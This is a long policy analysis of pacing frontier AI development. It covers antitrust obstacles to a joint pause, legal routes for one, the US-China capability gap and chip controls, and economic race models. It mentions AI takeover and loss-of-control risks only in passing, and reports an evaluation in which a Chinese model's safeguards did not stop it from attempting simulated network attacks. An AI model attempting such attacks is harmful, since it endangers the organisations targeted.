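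The next call was the employees' letter of July 28, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request is for US help in developing the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (roughly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google (roughly 2%). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

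By September some of the signers wanted to slow down sooner. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (Sloan (2026), *Pacing consensus*). On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argues for slower development and sets out a three-part plan. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, all responded favorably that day. Altman added that OpenAI would pace itself without waiting for Congress (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman*).

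In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws had already called on the companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They said the framework was not a replacement for government action, but that they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

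### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause applied even if its rivals kept going. The company dropped it in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. According to Time, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This provision therefore matters most if they judge that Anthropic has a clear lead.

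Other developers' policies also make safeguards depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In a 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

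These clauses make sense for each company on its own, since one company's caution achieves less if a rival releases something equally dangerous. But if several companies have them, one company's lapse can lead the others to loosen their safeguards too. California's SB 53 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a company that invokes a clause in its own framework is still following the framework.

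On November 18 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February change. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

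Anthropic had given its main defense in June, arguing that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. That is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker defense of the February change, because Anthropic replaced a promise that outsiders could hold it to with one that depends on a verification system nobody has built.

### How the law treats a joint pause

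Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning illegal whatever the justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

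Safety might not be a valid defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. A court might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who had never bought the product, but no court has decided such a case.

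The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how the companies arrange it. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stop work on it, and that other developers stop work on similar models until the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

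Verification and penalties make a pact more likely to last, but they also help a plaintiff prove the pact exists. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, rely on exchanging information, which a court could treat as evidence of a cartel.

European law covers the pause more explicitly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements that "limit or control" technical development. It would apply to American companies if their agreement affected customers in Europe. The companies could defend the pause if it met four conditions: it promotes technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and competition survives in a substantial part of the market. A joint pause fits the requirement of indispensability fairly well if no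 company would stop alone, but the requirement that competition survive is harder to meet if every leading developer joins.

US and European regulators have acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. These agreements delayed technology that would have made cars less harmful, whereas an AI pause would delay products that might themselves be dangerous. That is a good argument for treating a pause differently, but the agreements have a similar legal form.

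The penalties are much larger than those in the AI laws. A company convicted under the Sherman Act can be fined $100 million or more, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue:

10% × $50 billion = $5 billion

That is more than three times the largest fine the same company could face under the EU AI Act for neglecting its safety duties.

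### Shared safety standards

Companies have much more freedom to cooperate on safety if they make no agreement about how fast to develop AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of safety cooperation, including joint testing, reporting incidents to each other, exchanging safety methods, and pooling computing power for safety work. American courts would normally judge such projects under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to use that standard for qualifying joint research, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government.

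Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is open, nobody has to adopt it and everyone can use it on fair terms. The companies could therefore agree on a common test for hacking ability with little legal risk. If they also agreed that nobody would train a larger model until every company had passed the test, the standard would work like a pause and raise the same legal problem.

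Companies can also misuse safety standards against competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit, which they said was a fire risk, out of the American electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that they could be liable under antitrust law. A frontier AI standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would raise the suspicion that it was meant to keep out competitors.

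### The first lawsuit

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies mainly on Amodei's essay and the favorable replies that day, but also cites the July statement. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

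The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect such joint lobbying, even for a rule that would reduce competition.

There is little public evidence of a deal. Executives who praise a rival's essay haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and OpenAI said it paused because of its own accidents. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that they lost anything, since OpenAI and Google both released stronger models in November. But the suit shows that a real agreement could keep a company in court for years, even if it eventually won. If it lost, it would owe the plaintiffs three times their losses.

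### A 90-day pause by each legal route

Suppose three equally advanced companies agree to stop training more capable models for 90 days. They let an outside auditor check their data centers, and each keeps selling its existing models at prices it sets alone. If the pause stopped all capability research, Gan's equations imply that it would delay the end of the takeoff period by about one month if it came at the start, or about 2.6 months if it came at the halfway point. A company that paused alone at the halfway point would lower its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 29%, but if all three paused, each company's chance would stay at 33%.

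With a **private agreement**, the companies could begin the next day. The short duration, the fixed end date and the freedom to set prices would help them under the rule of reason, but they would first have to persuade a court to apply it. As a made-up example of the damages, suppose they have 50 million American subscribers paying $20 a month, and a court finds that the pause made the service worth 5% less for three months:

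50 million × $20 × 3 × 5% × 3 (triple damages) = $450 million

On Gan's numbers, this is little more than 1% of what a month's delay alone would cost OpenAI. Companies that believed the pause was necessary might accept that loss, but perhaps not the risk that executives would be prosecuted.

**Agency guidance** would remove part of that risk. The companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue a similar advisory opinion. Neither would stop the subscribers or a state attorney general from suing. A review can also take months, although in 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days. The European Commission can give informal guidance, which doesn't bind national courts.

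Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favored guidance over an exemption. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought that new technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily withdraw guidance. In June, the agencies were already reviewing their advice on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that new guidelines could specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

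A **statutory exemption** could protect the 90-day pause from private and state lawsuits as well. Congress could limit it to pauses that an outside body verifies, that end on a set date and that involve no agreement on prices. But an exemption would only permit the pause, not require it, so a fourth company could refuse to join and one of the three could leave after a month. It also wouldn't protect the companies from competition law in Europe.

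In September, OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be illegal (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while also seeking permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

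A **government-supervised agreement** might not need a new law. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government approves for national defense. The attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Governments have mostly used such agreements to increase supplies, so using one to stop AI training would be untested.

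A state could also supervise the pause. Under the "state action" doctrine, federal antitrust law doesn't apply to private conduct that a state has clearly authorized and actively supervises. California could pass a law that permits joint pauses and have its officials approve and monitor each one. The five legislators' statement isn't enough, because it isn't a law and doesn't provide any supervision. In the EU, government approval wouldn't normally excuse companies that remained free to compete.

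Finally, a **rule imposed by the state** would order all three companies to stop for 90 days. They would be obeying the law, so there would be no agreement between them to challenge. The rule would also bind a fourth company that refused to join, and a company that restarted early would face a regulator as well as objections from its rivals. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could eventually work this way, but the EU AI Act gives the Commission no general power to order an industry-wide training pause.

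| Route | Who could still bring an antitrust case in the US | Binds a fourth company |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | Federal agencies, states and customers | No |
| Agency guidance | States and customers, and the agencies if they change their minds | No |
| Statutory exemption | Nobody, if it also overrides state antitrust law | No |
| Supervised agreement | Anyone who can show that the companies went beyond what officials approved | No |
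| State-imposed rule | Nobody, for what the rule requires | Yes |

The slowest route therefore gives the strongest protection. Close rivals might not have time for it, but they could start on the shared work that is already legal. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can legally do more of this work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. If companies agreed now on tests and ways to verify a pause, a regulator could later order one much faster.

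### The charge of protecting incumbents

Critics with very different politics say that a slowdown would mainly protect the companies asking for it. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He says it is using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models (Fortune, 2026). Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) makes a similar argument and warns of a government-backed cartel of AI vendors. The venture capital firm he runs with Ben Horowitz invests in start-ups that such rules could hurt.

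Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of large technology companies, has argued that warnings about superintelligence also serve as advertising because they make the product sound extremely powerful. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company that is currently winning suggests it.

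The companies could certainly profit from a pause. Take the earlier made-up example of a $6 billion model that earns $400 million a week at the frontier and $100 million a week for 16 weeks afterward. If all three companies postpone their next models by 13 weeks, each sells its current one at the frontier for 29 weeks:

29 × $400 million + 16 × $100 million − $6 billion = $7.2 billion

Without the pause, the profit on that model is $2 billion. The pause delays the next model's profit, but 13 more weeks at the frontier are worth far more than the delay costs. This assumes that no outsider overtakes the companies and that customers keep paying.

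The safety argument can be true even if the companies making it stand to profit, since they also gain from avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin them. Defenders of the July statement also point out that its signers asked the government for something companies can't do alone, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). But a cartel and a sincere safety pact could both raise profits, so a regulator can't tell them apart by whether the companies gain.

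The terms of the pause are better evidence. If it binds only the three leaders, it helps the companies behind them. Meta was about four months behind in April, and a company that far behind could make up most of the gap during a 90-day pause. A license with a high fixed cost instead favors the larger companies. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half of revenue for one with $100 million.

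A government that wanted the delay without the extra profit for companies could set the length of the pause itself, exempt developers well below the frontier, and tax the extra profit or require companies to spend it on safety research. A company that supported the pause on those terms would be more convincing than one that asked only for an exemption from competition law.

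## Developers outside the regulator's reach

A rule that binds every American company still leaves Chinese developers free to work at full speed. Opponents of regulation argue that national rules would just give China the lead. The strength of that objection depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are and how much a particular rule slows the American ones.

### How far Chinese developers trail

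From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

The gap seemed to close in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites an American Enterprise Institute report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

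K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, where it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind overall and probably six. On Epoch's index, K3 scores 158 and Claude Fable 5 scores 163, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the five-point gap equals a little over four months, which supports Zvi's lower figure.

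Estimates for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro differ even more, although they rely on tests from the same firm, Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. By that measure, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score that much earlier. But *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; Qi Ruifeng, 祁瑞峰, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has 47 points on the firm's main Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5.2 has 65. Gaining those 18 points would take about nine months at OpenAI's autumn pace of about two points a month.

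K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the previous version of the Intelligence Index but 12th on the current one. Qi explains that the new version has more software engineering, more scientific research and more questions that the firm keeps private. Developers can't train for questions they haven't seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to what the model can do in practice, but it rests on only ten weeks of data about one company. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) also says that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months. A range of three to nine months is about as precise as the evidence allows. The American companies are therefore clear leaders over China if a safety delay lasts two months, but not if it lasts a year.

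The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's November comparison. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, so a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily mean a long lag.

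### Open-weight models

Moonshot publishes the parameters of its best models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. An American regulator could ban American companies from offering such a model, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

The British and American governments' testing institutes examined K3's hacking ability in July, days before Moonshot planned to release its parameters. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies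 mainly to small and badly protected companies.

Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a regulator keeps a model off the market because of a dangerous ability, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability within half a year, or somewhat later if the ability is hacking. Approval before release therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare. Software companies can fix many weaknesses in that time, but protection against biological weapons would probably take much longer.

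A ban on American open-weight models would achieve little by itself, because K3.1 Pro, a stronger model, would remain available. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

Regulators still have some control over large-scale use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. A government could require cloud companies to check who is renting and watch for signs of an attack, but a criminal group could rent chips in another country.

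### How long a lead would last

Suppose domestic developers are L months ahead, and a rule cuts their pace to a fraction s of a foreign rival's. In each month, the rival makes a full month of progress and the domestic developers make only s months of progress. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it lasts:

L ÷ (1 − s) months

A lead of eight months at half pace lasts 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 months.

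| Domestic pace under the rule | A 3-month lead lasts | An 8-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 8 months |
| Half | 6 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 32 months |
| Nine tenths | 30 months | 80 months |

In every row, the total delay to domestic developers equals their original lead by the time the rival catches up. A country with an eight-month lead can therefore delay its developers by eight months in total before losing that lead, whether all at once or over several years. The 7.7% cap on research in Gan's model causes a 12-month delay, which is longer than the highest estimate of the American lead. By the same method that gave 66% for a 25% cap, a delay of eight months would reduce the chance of catastrophe in his model from 75% to about 57%, and a delay of three months to about 68%. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the danger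 from Chinese developers working at full speed.

The formula treats the rival's pace as fixed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models and, above all, distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

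Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, and SCSP, a Washington think tank, cites about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, one of the four, reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. These are Anthropic's own figures, and SCSP warns that a narrowing gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that copying caused it. But if copying does help Chinese developers advance, they would slow down when American companies released fewer new models.

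Export controls on chips also affect the rival's pace. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte now, and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplied together, these ratios put Nvidia's total output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

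Chinese developers can get around this shortage if they can buy or rent American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reported in May 2026 that no rule capped how much advanced computing power Chinese customers could rent, and that nobody knew how much they were renting.

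Dividing the lead by the difference between the two paces allows for these effects. The next table assumes an eight-month lead and a rule that halves the American pace. The changes in the rival's pace are made up, because nobody has measured them.

| What happens to the rival | Rival's pace | The lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 16 months |
| A quarter of its pace came from copying, and that part halves too | 0.875 | 21 months |
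| Tighter chip controls slow it by a quarter | 0.75 | 32 months |
| Looser chip controls speed it up by a quarter | 1.25 | 11 months |

Chip policy could therefore matter as much as the speed limit. Tighter chip controls would double the time available, and looser ones would cut it by a third. The estimate for copying is less certain because a rival that is still behind can keep learning from models already on the market.

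Automated research could shorten the lead. Qi suspects that the American companies pulled ahead again this year partly because their models now help build the next ones. A Chinese developer that reached the same point would also speed up, and then catch up sooner than the formula predicts.

### Whether safety rules must give way

In September, President Trump gave the simplest version of the case against slowing down, saying that people who wanted to put "brakes" on AI wanted to stop American progress and that the United States was "leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). A more developed version is that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. If American companies slowed down and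 a less careful Chinese developer overtook them, the world would face the same danger and the United States would have less influence over it.

This argument is strongest against a long pause by one country with a short lead. A large lead instead supports delay, because it gives a country more time to be careful. If Trump is right about the size of the lead, the United States can delay longer than his critics assume without losing it.

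Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the case for speed on its own terms. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three false assumptions:

- **Deregulation produces a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
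- **Regulation slows innovation.** He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.
- **Moving faster makes a country safer.** In his view, it gives adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, then for biological weapons, and eventually leads to AI that nobody can control.

The evidence since then only partly supports the first reply. American companies have stayed ahead since 2023, and their lead has grown on the newest tests. But it is still under a year, and open-weight models spread most abilities within months. Even a short lead could be decisive if one country built superintelligence during that time, and Abiri's figures can't rule that out.

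His second reply works for only some rules. Publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor takes a company very little time, so the threat from China is a poor reason to oppose the state disclosure laws. A speed limit is meant to cause delay, and clearer laws would not change that. Requiring approval before release falls in between, because it can delay a release but companies can keep developing while they wait.

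Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing could lead to war as well as to defeat or loss of control. A country that feared a rival's breakthrough might attack first, or let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. They also argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American race could provoke the competition its supporters cite to justify it. But outsiders can't be sure of China's intentions, and a government racing in secret would have good reason to look uninterested.

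### A verified slowdown with China

An agreement to slow down equally would avoid much of this problem, because the lead would stay the same. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make such a deal and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

The central idea is that neither country should have to trust the other. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) and Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, describe the main steps:

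1. In the late 2020s, AI disrupts jobs and strengthens cyberattacks enough to persuade both governments to negotiate.
2. They track chip shipments and large data centers until they can account for 98.5% of AI chips. Auditors inspect the approved sites, and each country can see what the other is doing. The technology to verify this takes one to two years to develop.
3. AI develops quickly under these controls in the early 2030s.
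4. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause when their models match human geniuses, and use the time for research on keeping AI under control.
5. They then deploy millions of these models, and develop superintelligence only at the end of the decade.

Much of the computing power would be in countries outside the agreement, under military watch, according to *5 Plan A scenarios*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them into the data centers. Checking the chips' locations remotely would require new mechanisms on the chips.

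If 98.5% of AI chips are tracked, about one in 67 is not. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls 67-fold in about four years. A secret project that gathered all the untracked chips could then do what would have taken every AI chip in the world when tracking began. The plan assumes ten years will pass before secret computing power becomes a serious threat, so it depends on slowing the search for more efficient methods as well as tracking chips.

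Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the more basic objection that the plan would attract China with the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept: access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. Better verification can't settle this disagreement, which is about who benefits from the deal rather than about cheating.

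Other critics compared chip tracking to a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison and cites a Washington insider's complaint that technology people describe ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce. Tracking would mostly affect owners of large data centers, but it would become more intrusive if a dangerous model could run on a few dozen chips.

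The timetable may also be too slow. If the verification technology takes two years to develop and AI progress continues at the current rate measured by METR, the length of the tasks the companies' models can complete will grow about a hundredfold before the deal can start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter treaty, also led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and ban research that moves toward superintelligence, while leaving today's AI applications available. It would allow more time than Plan A but require both governments to give up more.

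### Where governments stand

The two governments have so far agreed on much less. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit development. As the summit ended, Trump ruled out closer cooperation, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

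Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. Xi wanted China and the United States to address AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Xi's call for cooperation is only weak evidence that China would accept inspections, since the country that is behind has the most to gain from a joint slowdown.

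UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN can't impose such a framework on the United States or China.

A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

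China's laws could do more than these declarations to answer the objection about rivals, because they would bind the developers that American law can't reach. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards delayed Chinese developers as much as American rules delayed American ones, the lead would stay the same without a treaty. Each government would still need a way to check that the other was enforcing its law.

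## How a clear lead changes the incentive to slow down

American developers as a group could slow down for several months before Chinese companies caught up. A single company far enough ahead of all its rivals could do the same on its own. Its incentive to slow down depends on what its lead is worth, and models of AI races produce different results.

### Trading a lead for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) developed the race model that Bova and colleagues later used to study windfall clauses. In this model, a lead is useful only for winning, so a team with a larger lead than it needs can use the excess for safety.

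A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

If the teams know the gap between them, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, because with anything higher the second team would gain by overtaking. If the gap is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety. With e = 0.8, the results for a small and a large gap are:

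- **A gap of 0.1:** The leader chooses a safety level of 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If it chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a level just below 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.1 for losing.
- **A gap of 0.6:** The leader chooses 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%.

For a given gap between the top two teams, the number of teams further back doesn't affect the chance of disaster. But the top two are likely to be closer together when more teams are racing. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 59% with two teams to 79% with five.

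Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams can be safer if they don't know who is ahead. In the two-team example, if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.625, and the chance of disaster is 37.5% instead of 59%. Telling them the gap makes the outcome safer only if the gap is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can restrain each other more easily if they see each other's progress. But the teams in the older model choose only once, so none can promise to hold back if the others do. They can use information about each other's progress only to decide how hard to compete.

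### When every step of a lead earns money

The race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no finish line. A firm earns more the further ahead it is, so slowing down always reduces its profit, even if it stays in the lead.

Fudenberg and Koh work out the best plan for a leader whose rival will race until it draws level. The leader may advance to a chosen distance past the safety threshold, then stop until safety knowledge or the rival catches up. Going a little past the threshold can be worthwhile if the hazard there is still small. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader never stops, because the wait would be long and dangerous. When safety knowledge advances at half speed, a leader 0.5 units past the threshold has to wait one unit of time for it to catch up, which is almost nine months if two racing firms' profits double every six months.

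In the paper's numerical example, the effective hazard is 0.9, a level at which tied firms could end up either racing or pacing. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety knowledge, the rival draws level in 0.2 units of time, or seven to eight weeks using the same conversion.

The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does after catching up. If the rival never slows, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing throughout. But if the rival holds back after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.370 by the same formulas. The table extends the example to longer leads.

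| Lead | Slow down; rival later holds back | Slow down; rival never does | Race from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.345 |

In this model, a longer lead makes slowing down less attractive, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues find. A leader that slows down gives up growth while its rival catches up, and joint restraint begins only afterward, so a longer lead means a longer wait for that benefit. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 units ahead (only two and a half months on the same conversion) would race even if its rival were certain to hold back later.

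The firms in this example are extremely impatient, however. If their discount rate were 1.1 instead of 3, the limit would rise to about eight months. With a constant hazard above 1.0, a leader at the threshold would slow down whatever its lead and whatever it expected from its rival.

### What a year's lead leaves at stake

In Gan's model, companies compete for a prize worth half the industry's value. A year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning it only from 33% to 55%. If the company spent six months of that lead on safety, its chance would fall to 44%.

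Gan assumes the companies start level, but his payoff formula also gives the loss from delay for a company that already has a lead. The losses below are percentages of each company's own expected value.

| Lead over two level rivals | Leader's chance of the prize | Cost to the leader of a month's delay | Cost to either rival of a month's delay |
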